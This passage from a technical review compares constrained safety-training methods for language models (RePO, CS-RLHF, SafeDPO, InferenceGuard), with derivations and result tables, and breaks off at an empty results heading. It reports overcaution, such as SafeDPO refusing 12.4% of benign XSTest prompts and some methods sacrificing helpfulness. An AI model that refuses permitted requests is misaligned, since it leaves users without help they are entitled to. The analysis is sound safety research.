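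The per-response constraint is the case where α is zero. No model can have a probability of unsafe responses below zero, so none can satisfy the constraint with room to spare, and Slater's condition fails. On prompt B, the upper bound is log(½ · e^(4−λ) + ½), which approaches the true optimum of −0.69 as λ rises but never equals it. At λ = 10, the model still complies about 0.25% of the time. No finite multiplier solves the problem, so strong duality fails in the form that a training algorithm would need.

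Some methods accept an approximation. Khalifa and colleagues cap multipliers that would otherwise become infinite and say this is accurate enough. *Saute RL* (2022), a method for control problems, defines the exact problem with an infinite cost for violations and approximates it with a large finite cost. According to the paper, this approximation may be poor in some settings. Kim and colleagues instead start from a reward of minus infinity for unsafe responses, so their derivation has no multiplier.

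Neural networks can introduce a gap between the two values. The argument so far lets the model be any probability distribution, so a half-and-half mixture of two allowed models is also allowed. But a network may have no parameter setting that produces this mixture. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap is small if the available networks can closely approximate such mixtures. This is reassuring for large models, though it doesn't establish that a particular training run will find the solution.

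### Where prompt-dependent multipliers come from

Separate multipliers came from reinforcement learning for control, where an agent such as a robot moves through a series of states. A prompt corresponds to the agent's starting state.

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version with neural networks. The researchers wanted robots to succeed at a task with as little effort as possible, so they constrained the reward instead of a safety cost. They noticed that a walking robot could meet a minimum average speed by alternating between walking too fast and too slowly. They therefore required the expected reward to be high enough in every state, and trained a network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. This assumes that similar states need similar multipliers. They also pointed out that a fixed limit can't be met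 in some states, such as when a pendulum is still swinging up.

Ma and colleagues applied the idea to safety two years later. Their constraint limits the mean total cost from each starting state, which is the per-prompt mean constraint in a different setting. They interpret a multiplier of zero as a sign that the limit has no effect in that state, a positive finite one as a sign that the limit reduces the reward, and one that keeps growing as a sign that no policy can meet the limit. In practice, they treated values above 2 as infinite.

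They tested the method on two simulated tasks in which a robot collects rewards while avoiding obstacles. At most 10% of its actions were allowed to be dangerous. The comparison methods, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, apply the limit to the average over starting states. The table shows how many of 100 test episodes broke the limit, and the average reward at the end of training.

| Method | Point-Button: episodes over the limit | Point-Button: reward | Car-Goal: episodes over the limit | Car-Goal: reward |
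|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 3 | 17.1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 52 | 18.8 | 69 | 12.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 66 | 20.5 | 47 | 11.0 |
| CPO | 73 | 25.7 | 77 | 18.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal shows the weakness of an average limit most clearly. Its average rate of dangerous actions was 9.8%, just within the limit, but almost half of the test episodes exceeded it. The results don't isolate the effect of separate multipliers, because Feasible Actor-Critic was also more cautious overall, with an average rate of only about 6%. A stricter average limit might have prevented some of the other methods' failures too.

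Ma and colleagues also state a theorem that the best policy under the per-state limit earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the average limit. When every starting state is feasible, it can't earn more, because, as they prove, every policy that meets the per-state limit also meets the average limit. Their method did earn more reward than the others on three walking tasks with a speed limit, but this must come from better training rather than from the constraint.

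Other authors use "state-wise" for a stricter requirement. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, uses it to mean that every step must stay within the cost limit. For example, a robot may release a glass only above a stable surface. This stricter requirement corresponds to the per-response constraint.

Limiting damage in every episode is stricter than limiting average damage, even when all episodes start from the same state. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left at each step, which adds one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must be at most 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies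 earn an average reward of 5, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes.

### Training and capping many multipliers

Separate multipliers are harder to train than a single one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one shared multiplier makes an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. But networks that output multipliers tend to oscillate, because the multiplier lags behind the agent's behaviour and the penalty is first too weak and then too strong. The network can also spread a high penalty from a dangerous state to safe states that resemble it, or lose the penalty for a dangerous state that the agent has stopped visiting.

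Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, before the multiplier has had time to adjust. They also calculate a target value for each multiplier and train the network to predict it, instead of adjusting the network's parameters directly. They report more stable training, with better safety and reward than earlier methods.

Similar problems could arise with language models. The first-round prompt set in Safe RLHF would need 5,318 multipliers, and two responses per prompt give a very noisy estimate of each mean cost. If the model complies on prompt B half the time, the true mean cost is zero, but two sampled responses average +5 or −5 half the time. A multiplier network could pool information from similar prompts, but it might also give a question about killing a frozen computer program the high multiplier appropriate for questions about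 killing people.

Constrained learning, a separate line of work, studies the same kind of constraint for machine learning in general. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) uses one multiplier for each average constraint. For each "pointwise" constraint, which must hold on every example, it uses one multiplier per training example. Its analysis assumes that some model meets the constraints with room to spare, an assumption similar to Slater's condition.

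Boero and colleagues recommend capping every multiplier at a value γ to prevent multipliers from becoming too large. A large multiplier marks an example that strongly affects the best solution relative to how often it appears in the data. They prove that the capped problem is the dual of one in which each example may exceed its limit, with a penalty of γ in the objective for each unit of excess. This tends to relax the limit on only a few examples.

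If the multiplier for prompt B is capped at 0.3, for instance, it can't reach the required 0.4. The model then complies 73% of the time, and its mean cost on B is +2.3 instead of zero. On a prompt where the cost model rejects every response, a cap stops the multiplier from growing forever and dominating the network's training. The developer has to accept that some prompts will exceed the limit, but can check which multipliers have reached the cap to find prompts that may need closer inspection.

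## How does rectifying the cost enforce safety on each prompt?

The per-response constraint seems to need a separate condition for every response the model can give. Peng and colleagues reduce all of these to one condition on an average. They replace the cost with the rectified cost, max(C,0), which equals the cost of an unsafe response and is zero for a safe one. The constraint becomes:

E[max(C(x,y), 0)] = 0

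Since no rectified cost is negative, the average rectified cost is positive if any training prompt has even a small chance of getting an unsafe response. For example, if prompt A has a cost of −10 and prompt B a cost of +5, the ordinary average is −2.5, but the rectified average is +2.5 because prompt A's cost becomes zero and can't offset prompt B's.

The idea comes from online convex optimisation, the study of algorithms that make a decision in each of many rounds. Earlier work in that field limited the total of a constraint function g over all rounds. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, pointed out that rounds where g was negative could then cancel out violations in other rounds, so they limited the total of max(g,0)² instead. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) attributes the problem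 to the older measure adding up the rounds before removing negative values.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Theorem 1 in the RePO paper states that the per-response problem is equivalent to this one:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R(x,y)] + β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ · E[max(C(x,y), 0)]

To prove it, we fix any model and maximize the expression over λ. If the model never responds unsafely, the last term is zero and λ has no effect. If it has any chance of responding unsafely, the average in the last term is positive, so the expression grows without limit as λ increases. The inner maximum is therefore infinite for every model that breaks the constraint. This means the outer minimum is attained by the best model that satisfies the constraint, which is the solution to the original problem.

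The proof doesn't need Slater's condition, but it assumes that λ is chosen after the model. Training instead adjusts the model to the current λ, and no finite λ solves the per-response problem exactly. The theorem also can't be used to rank real networks, because training can't reduce the probability of an unsafe text to exactly zero, so the inner maximum is infinite for every setting of the parameters. The theorem is more useful as a description of what training approaches as λ grows.

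### How RePO trains the model

One step of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The current model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm splits the batch into safe responses, with a cost of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
3. Safe responses enter the PPO objective with their reward only. Unsafe responses enter it with reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ.
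4. The combined objective updates the model.
5. The mean rectified cost of the batch, multiplied by a step size α, is added to λ, up to a maximum λ_max.

In RePO, step 5 never lowers λ, whereas Safe RLHF lowers it whenever the average cost is below the limit. RePO's λ stays constant only if the batch has no unsafe response or λ has reached its maximum. An early version of the paper calls the method "primal-dual", but the revised version says that λ is not a Lagrange multiplier. Peng and colleagues explain that strong duality is likely to fail for such a strict constraint, so they treat λ as a penalty that grows as violations accumulate. They add that the value of λ stops mattering once every response is safe.

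The maximum keeps λ from growing too fast to control. For Alpaca-7B, λ started at 1 and could rise to 15, with a step size of 0.1. Before safety training, this model's responses to the test prompts had an average cost of 6.24, and their average rectified cost must be at least as high. If training batches stayed at that level, λ would reach 15 within 23 steps. It would take longer as the model improved, but once λ reached 15, RePO would use a fixed penalty.

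The split in step 2 is necessary because PPO doesn't use the cost directly. It uses the advantage, which is a response's cost minus the average cost that another network, the critic, predicts. If responses to a prompt have an average cost of +8, an unsafe response with cost +3 has an advantage of −5. Rectifying the advantage would turn this into zero and remove the penalty. If the average is −10, a safe response with cost −4 has an advantage of +6, which would remain as a penalty after rectifying. The algorithm therefore checks the sign of the cost instead.

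When most responses to a prompt are unsafe, the split discards the strongest cost signal. Suppose the model complies with prompt B 90% of the time, at a cost of +5, and refuses otherwise, at a cost of −5. The average cost is +4, so the cost advantage is only +1 for complying but −9 for refusing. RePO doesn't use that −9 because it trains on refusals with reward alone, and a refusal usually has a lower reward than compliance.

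Rectifying each cost before calculating the advantages would avoid this and follow the theoretical objective more closely. The average rectified cost would be 4.5, and refusing would have an advantage of −4.5, so training would encourage refusing. The published algorithm still improves safety considerably in experiments, perhaps because many prompts start with a mix of safe and unsafe responses.

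### What a finite penalty achieves

For a fixed λ, the ideal model under the rectified objective is:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((R(x,y) − λ · max(C(x,y), 0))/β)

Suppose complying with a prompt has reward 4, refusing is safe and has reward 0, β is 1, and the reference model chooses each option half the time. If complying has a cost of +5, the odds of complying are e^(4 − 5λ) to 1. The table compares this with a milder case where complying has a cost of +0.5.

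| λ | Compliance at cost +5 | Compliance at cost +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 27% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 15 | almost 0 | 2.9% |

A modest penalty nearly eliminates the seriously unsafe response but has little effect on the mildly unsafe one, which about 62% of annotators would still call unsafe. The break-even λ for each unsafe response is its extra reward divided by its cost, which is 0.8 for the serious case and 8 for the mild one. With a smaller β, compliance changes more sharply around this point. At the β of 0.05 that Peng and colleagues used, λ = 1 would reduce the probability of compliance to about two in a billion in the serious case (cost +5), but compliance would remain almost certain in the mild case (cost +0.5).

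With the rectified cost, raising λ doesn't change the relative odds of safe responses, so the penalty doesn't push the model to replace a helpful safe answer with an even safer refusal. In the earlier example with a partial answer, λ = 2 on the signed cost made the model refuse almost every time. With the same λ on the rectified cost, the model usually gives the partial answer and complies only about 0.01% of the time, which is nearly the same result as a complete ban.

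There is also a general bound on the harm that remains. Let the loss on a prompt be the amount by which a complete ban on unsafe responses would lower the training objective there. Then:

mean rectified cost on the prompt ≤ loss/λ

This holds because the ideal model must score at least as well as the best fully safe model, so its penalty can't exceed what it gains by being unsafe. In the serious case with two responses, the loss is 4.02. At λ = 2, the bound is 2.0 and the actual mean rectified cost is 0.012.

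As with an overall chance constraint, the remaining harm can be concentrated on a few prompts. If the average rectified cost over 5,318 equally likely prompts were 0.01, ten prompts could each have a mean rectified cost of 5.3 while the rest had none.

For some constraints, a finite penalty gives the exact solution. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalises the amount by which an agent's average cost exceeds its limit and shows that a large enough finite weight is enough. For limits that apply to each state separately, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) requires the weight to be at least as large as the largest multiplier, which may tend to infinity in critically dangerous states. The per-response constraint has this problem on every prompt where the unconstrained ideal model has some chance of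 responding unsafely.

*CSPO* (2026) warns that very large weights can also make training updates noisier and agents overly cautious. It adds that a finite weight is exact only for certain penalties with a sharp corner, such as max(·,0), and only under further conditions. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the violation, usually needs an infinite weight because its slope approaches zero near the limit.

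### Rectifying the average cost

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, also uses a rectifier but applies it after averaging. Its method, CS-RLHF, has this objective, to which training adds the usual KL penalty:

maximise E[R(x,y)] − λ · max(E[C(x,y)] − d, 0)

Here d is the limit on the average cost, and λ is a fixed weight, set to 20 in the published configuration. The cost is the probability that a classifier assigns to a response being unsafe, so it lies between 0 and 1. Even without negative costs, responses below the limit can offset those above it. With d = 0.5, half the responses could have a cost of 1 if the other half had a cost of 0.

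By Theorem 4.1 in the paper, if no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best model under this objective has an average cost of at most d + ε and earns at least as much reward as the best model that meets the limit.

A model that meets the limit has no penalty, so its score equals its reward. The penalised model's score is at least as high, and its penalty can only lower that score, so its reward must also be at least as high. This proves the reward claim. For the cost claim, suppose the penalised model exceeded the limit by more than ε. Its score would be less than R_max − λε, which is at most zero. If the model that meets the limit has a reward of at least zero, it would then have the higher score, contradicting the fact that the penalised model has the highest score.

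The last step requires nonnegative rewards, which the theorem doesn't assume. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument still works with λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. But the theorem guarantees little about the trained models, because Pandit and colleagues choose λ by experiment, without using R_max. With λ = 20, guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 0.1 would require rewards between 0 and 2. PPO may also fail to find the best model.

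When some model has an expected cost strictly below the limit and λ is larger than the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the penalised objective has the same solution as the expected-cost constraint. CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF then have the same ideal model if they use the same cost model and limit. A fixed penalty may make training more stable, but it doesn't remove safety compensation. Pandit and colleagues say that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. They argue that a per-sample limit would be brittle because it would make training focus on the worst violation among all possible responses.

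RePO avoids part of this objection because it penalises the average violation rather than the largest, so a single bad response among many thousands has little effect on an update. But RePO can still be sensitive to errors in the cost model. If the cost model wrongly labels every response to one prompt as unsafe, that prompt increases λ each time it appears, until λ reaches its maximum.

### Why the place of the rectifier matters

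Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The function max(·,0) is convex, and m(x) is the mean cost on prompt x. Applying the inequality first to the responses within each prompt and then to the prompts gives:

max(E[C], 0) ≤ E[max(m(x), 0)] ≤ E[max(C, 0)]

The middle quantity is zero exactly when every prompt meets the per-prompt mean constraint. The table below gives all three quantities for the two models compared earlier. The uneven model always has a cost of −10 on prompt A and +5 on prompt B. The erratic model has a cost of −10 half the time and +5 the other half, on both prompts.

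| Where the rectifier goes | Uneven model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average, max(E[C],0) | 0 | 0 |
| Each prompt's mean, E[max(m(x),0)] | 2.5 | 0 |
| Each response's cost, E[max(C,0)] | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Only the per-response rectifier detects the unsafe responses of both models. Rectifying each prompt's mean cost would be a compromise, and a finite weight can then be enough to give the exact solution. In the earlier example where refusals on prompt B had a cost of −5, any weight above 0.4 would do so on that prompt. But estimating each mean would require several responses per prompt.

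In each update, CS-RLHF compares the batch's mean cost with the limit. If the mean is above the limit, the update penalises cost across the whole batch, so lowering the cost of an already safe response still reduces the penalty. If the mean is below the limit, the update applies no cost penalty, even to unsafe responses.

Batch size therefore changes how strict the method is. Suppose 20% of responses have a cost of 1, the rest have a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.4. The true average cost is 0.2, which is within the limit, but about 18% of batches of four would exceed the limit by chance and trigger the penalty. In batches of 128, this would almost never happen. With one response per batch, the method would rectify each response's cost separately, as RePO's objective does.

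The published settings list d as −0.4 and −0.5. Taken literally, these values would keep the penalty always on, because the cost is never negative. The minus signs probably reflect a different convention in the code, since the paper uses 0.5 as the safety threshold elsewhere.

Pandit and colleagues also use Jensen's inequality when they choose among several candidate responses to a prompt. They can't easily calculate the model's average cost at that point, so they rectify the cost of each candidate, which gives a stricter penalty.

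### RePO's results

Peng and colleagues posted the RePO paper in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The results below come from the revision. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract describes the same per-prompt constraints and rectified updates.

The experiments started from two models, Alpaca-7B and a version of Llama 3.2-3B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs in separate stages for helpfulness and safety. The cost model judged responses to the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from the Safe RLHF project. GPT-4o judged responses to 100 of those prompts and to four other prompt sets, which cover physical safety, hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions.

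| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe rate, cost model | Safe rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
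| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO had the highest safe rate on both starting models according to both judges. It also kept or slightly improved the average reward, while Safe RLHF lowered it. SACPO gained the most reward on Llama, but only about half of its responses were safe according to the cost model.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe responses. With Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, which would meet even a limit of −10, but 9.4% of its responses were unsafe.

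RePO's average cost was even lower, although its penalty doesn't reward costs below zero. The model's responses evidently didn't settle near the border between safe and unsafe. Training may have taught it to refuse or warn in general, and the cost model scores such responses as very safe.

The cost model also guided the training, so it tends to overrate the safety of the responses. But GPT-4o's safe rates are lower largely because its prompts were harder. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o rated 94% of responses from the RePO-trained Alpaca-7B safe, close to the cost model's 96.1% on the full test set. For Safe RLHF the figures were 81% and 90.6%, and for SACPO 69% and 80.7%. RePO's lead was larger under GPT-4o, so the cost model doesn't seem to have exaggerated it on this type of prompt.

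Results on the other sets were less consistent. On physical safety, GPT-4o rated only 49% of RePO's Alpaca responses safe, though the figure for Safe RLHF was just 22%. On the 40 prompts about controversial topics, SACPO scored 80.5% and RePO 67.5%.

GPT-4o also compared pairs of responses. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B, it preferred RePO's response 63% of the time and Safe RLHF's 18%, and the rest were ties. With Llama, it preferred each method's response 42% of the time. Its instructions gave priority to harmlessness but also included helpfulness and level of detail as criteria, so longer refusals may have had an advantage. When a user asked for a baseball player's home address, the Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF refused in one sentence, while the RePO model refused in a long paragraph with advice on privacy and a disclaimer about machine learning.

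Peng and colleagues argue that comparing RePO with Safe RLHF isolates the effect of the rectifier, but their settings make this doubtful. For Alpaca-7B, they used Safe RLHF and SACPO models released by other researchers. For Llama, they trained all three methods themselves, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. They also multiplied RePO's reward term by 0.05, which makes the cost count 20 times more relative to reward, and list no such factor for Safe RLHF. The results are therefore stronger evidence that RePO works as a whole than that the rectifier is the reason it works.

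### CS-RLHF's results

Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the objective. To test each change separately, they trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective, and had people judge one response per prompt. The prompts came from two sources, their own test set and JailbreakBench, a public set that supplied 200 jailbreak prompts. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, also judged the JailbreakBench responses.

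| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts: safe | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified average | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified average | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

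On JailbreakBench, the new objective raised the human-judged safe rate by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new cost model. Since the two objectives can have the same ideal solution, these gains probably come from differences in training, such as the large fixed weight, or from the limits used. The experiment compares two ways of enforcing an average limit, so it doesn't show whether rectifying each response's cost would work better.

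In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred CS-RLHF's response for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. Against SACPO, the result was much closer, at 554 to 509.

The size of the penalty mattered too. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every response's cost was below the safety threshold, but many responses had much lower rewards. This may be partly because the penalty also pushes responses that are already safe towards lower costs whenever the batch average is over the limit. RePO's penalty doesn't apply to those responses, though its updates can still affect them indirectly because all prompts share the same network.

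## Can unsafe responses be banned outright, in training or during generation?

RePO's finite penalty makes unsafe responses rare, but only an infinite one would rule them out. Developers can try to impose such a ban in training by editing the examples that the model learns from, as Kim and colleagues do in SafeDPO. They can also leave the model unchanged and check its text during generation, as InferenceGuard does.

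### Training directly on pairs of responses

SafeDPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. In RLHF, the ideal model is proportional to π₀ · exp(R/β). Solving for the reward gives:

R(x,y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The scaling factor Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Developers can therefore fit the language model itself to the comparisons. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is:

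−log σ(g), where g = β · log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))

The gap g measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The pairs are fixed in advance, so the model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

### From a reward of minus infinity to swapped pairs

SafeDPO gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The ideal model is then the reward-trained model restricted to safe responses, as the per-response constraint requires. Kim and colleagues work out how this new reward would change the comparisons:

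- **Both responses are safe.** Their rewards haven't changed, so the comparison stands.
- **Only one response is safe.** The safe response wins with certainty. If annotators preferred the unsafe one, SafeDPO swaps the two.
- **Both responses are unsafe.** The difference between their rewards is undefined, and SafeDPO discards the pair.

Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the edited pairs. The method needs helpfulness comparisons and a safe/unsafe label for each response, but no harmlessness rankings or cost model.

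The published paper argues that discarding pairs with two unsafe responses leaves the objective unchanged. The first version kept these pairs in their original order and claimed the same equivalence. The difference is undefined for these pairs, so it can't show which version is right, and the choice is a matter of design. Discarding them seems wiser, since keeping them would teach the model to prefer the more helpful of two unsafe responses.

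The derivation assumes that the reference model's safe responses to each prompt have a total probability of at least δ, and that rewards lie between R_min and R_max. Kim and colleagues start with a finite penalty K for any unsafe response and let it grow. They prove that the ideal model's probability of an unsafe response is at most ε on every prompt once:

K ≥ (R_max − R_min) + β · log((1 − δ)/δ) + β · log((1 − ε)/ε)

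Suppose rewards range from 0 to 4, β is 1 and δ is one half. A penalty of 8.6 then limits the risk to 1%. If δ is one in a million, the penalty only has to rise to 22.4. In theory, one finite penalty can therefore enforce the chance constraint on every prompt, including those where the reference model almost never responds safely.

### The safety margin

When a pair has one safe and one unsafe response, SafeDPO also subtracts a margin Δ from the gap g in the loss. This doesn't change the optimum, because the ideal model never gives the unsafe response and its gap is therefore infinite with or without the margin. The margin has no effect on the other pairs.

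A real network never reaches an infinite gap, so the margin does affect training. Each update has a weight of σ(Δ − g), where Δ is the margin and g is the gap. At the start g is zero, so the weight is 0.5 without a margin and almost 1 with the margin of 10 that Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. With their β of 0.1, the weight falls to 0.5 only after the odds of the unsafe response against the safe one have fallen by a factor of e^100. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful. Kim and colleagues explain that pushing too hard against unsafe responses can damage the model's text overall.

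*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same margin from a finite penalty, under which the ideal model still sometimes gives unsafe responses. This is compatible with the claim that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged, because the two results apply to different data. In the original pairs, unsafe responses sometimes win, which keeps the best gap finite. After the swap, they never beat a safe response, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. The ban therefore comes from the swap, and the margin mainly affects how strongly training pushes towards it.

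### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

The proofs concern an average over all the pairs the reference model could produce. The training set has about 27,000 pairs, which provide no direct information about any other response.

Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt 50% of the time, gives one harmful answer 30% of the time and gives a different harmful answer 20% of the time. The training set has a single pair for this prompt, in which the refusal beats the first harmful answer. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of these two responses, so it approaches zero whether the model always refuses or gives the second harmful answer 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time.

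The second outcome is unlikely, because a network that learns to avoid one harmful answer usually avoids similar ones too. But the theorem doesn't cover this kind of generalisation.

There is evidence that probability moves to responses outside the pairs. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found that the preferred responses became markedly less likely when they trained Gemma-2 with either DPO or SafeDPO. The loss allows this as long as the rejected responses become less likely even faster. Across base models from eight families, SafeDPO was among the safest methods on harmful prompts, but it refused more benign prompts and gave lower-quality answers. The lost probability therefore seems to have gone mostly to other cautious responses. Cherednichenko and Klypa were testing their own rival method, and they ran SafeDPO with its published settings instead of tuning it for each model.

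Training on a fixed set of pairs also risks overfitting. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report severe overfitting in safety training with DPO. They attribute it to models understanding one response in a pair better than the other.

SafeDPO also discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. If the reference model answers a prompt safely with probability s, a random pair is discarded with probability (1 − s)², which is 25% when s is 50% and 98% when s is 1%. SafeDPO therefore learns least from the prompts that the reference model is least likely to answer safely. Developers could fill this gap by writing a refusal for each of these prompts and pairing it with one of the unsafe responses.

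### SafeDPO's results

Kim and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B on the PKU-SafeRLHF data and compared SafeDPO with several other methods. "DPO, filtered" is DPO trained after removing every pair whose preferred response is unsafe. Helpfulness is scaled so that the reference model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness comparisons scores 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones, many of which sound harmful, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

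| Method | Helpfulness | Safe rate, cost model | Safe rate, GPT-4 | XSTest: safe on harmful prompts | XSTest: benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% | – | – |
| DPO, helpfulness | 10 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, filtered | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
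| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% |

The filtered version of DPO is the most informative comparison, because SafeDPO trains on the same pairs plus the swapped ones. When Kim and colleagues gave the filtered version SafeDPO's margin of 10, its safe rate rose to only 62.1%. Most of SafeDPO's gain therefore comes from the swapped pairs, in which a safe response is ranked above one that annotators had found more helpful.

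Human annotators saw much less difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. They judged two responses to each of 100 test questions, and rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's as safe. They rated about half of each method's responses helpful. GPT-4 had rated 100% of SafeDPO's responses safe, partly because it judged them more leniently.

Kim and colleagues also ran Safe RLHF with a reduced batch size to save memory, which may have weakened it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tested both methods on Llama 3.2 3B and found that Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and safety better.

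SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the benign XSTest prompts, about four times as many as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of the constraint, but the constraint barely changes the ideal model on prompts whose ordinary answers are safe. The refusals more likely come from how the network generalises, since it was trained on many pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a direct answer. If so, better training data could reduce them without loosening the constraint.

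SafeDPO's clearest advantage is that it needs less time and memory to train. Training took 23 minutes, compared with almost 10 hours for Safe RLHF, including the time to train its reward and cost models. SafeDPO also keeps two networks in memory instead of six.

### Checking responses during generation

The simplest way to ban unsafe responses during generation is to sample a response, check it with the cost model and try again if it is unsafe. Repeating this until a response passes gives exactly the reference model's distribution restricted to responses that the cost model classifies as safe, which training can only approximate.

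Resampling until a response is safe can take many attempts. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability s, it needs 1/s attempts on average, which is 2 when s is one half and 100 when s is 1%. With a maximum of 128 attempts and s = 1%, the model would still fail to produce a safe response about 28% of the time.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduce InferenceGuard, which tries to reduce this waste by checking responses before they are complete. "Almost surely" means with probability one. The method gives each response a safety budget, set to 10 in the experiments, and subtracts the safety cost of each token as the model generates it. The remaining budget z changes like this:

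zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

Here cₜ is the cost of the current token, and γ is a discount factor of 0.999. Ignoring the discount, costs of 4, 3 and 2 would leave a budget of 1, and another cost of 2 would exceed it. A response with budget left at the end keeps its normal reward, while one that runs out gets a reward of minus infinity.

This technique, called state augmentation, comes from *Saute RL*. It adds the remaining budget to the state, alongside the prompt and the text so far. The best next token then depends only on the current state, so the problem no longer needs a separate constraint or a multiplier.

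Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected reward, it stays within the budget with probability one. A response that breaks the budget has a reward of minus infinity, so giving it any positive probability would make the expected reward minus infinity too. Like SafeDPO's theorem, this result describes the ideal solution and doesn't show that a practical method will find it.

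### How InferenceGuard searches

In practice, InferenceGuard searches for a good response in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. The model generates 128 candidate continuations.
2. A program scores each one. A complete response scores its reward if it is within the budget and receives a large penalty otherwise. For a partial response, a small network called the critic predicts whether the budget will last and what the final reward will be.
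3. If no candidate passes, the model tries once more, without the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed candidates.
4. The program keeps the best quarter of the candidates, and the model continues from them.

The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters and takes the language model's internal state as input. It is trained on five complete responses to each training prompt, so it predicts how the model would continue without the search. It may therefore reject some partial responses that the search could have led to a safe ending.

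The algorithm returns its best candidate even if every candidate has failed, so the practical version doesn't guarantee safety. A fixed refusal could replace the failed response in these cases if the cost model accepts the refusal.

The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so that a spent budget can't recover. But Ji and colleagues use the cost model from Safe RLHF, whose scores can be negative, and many of their reported averages are below zero. If negative costs enter the running total, safety compensation could return within a single response, with a very safe opening offsetting harmful text later on.

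### InferenceGuard's results

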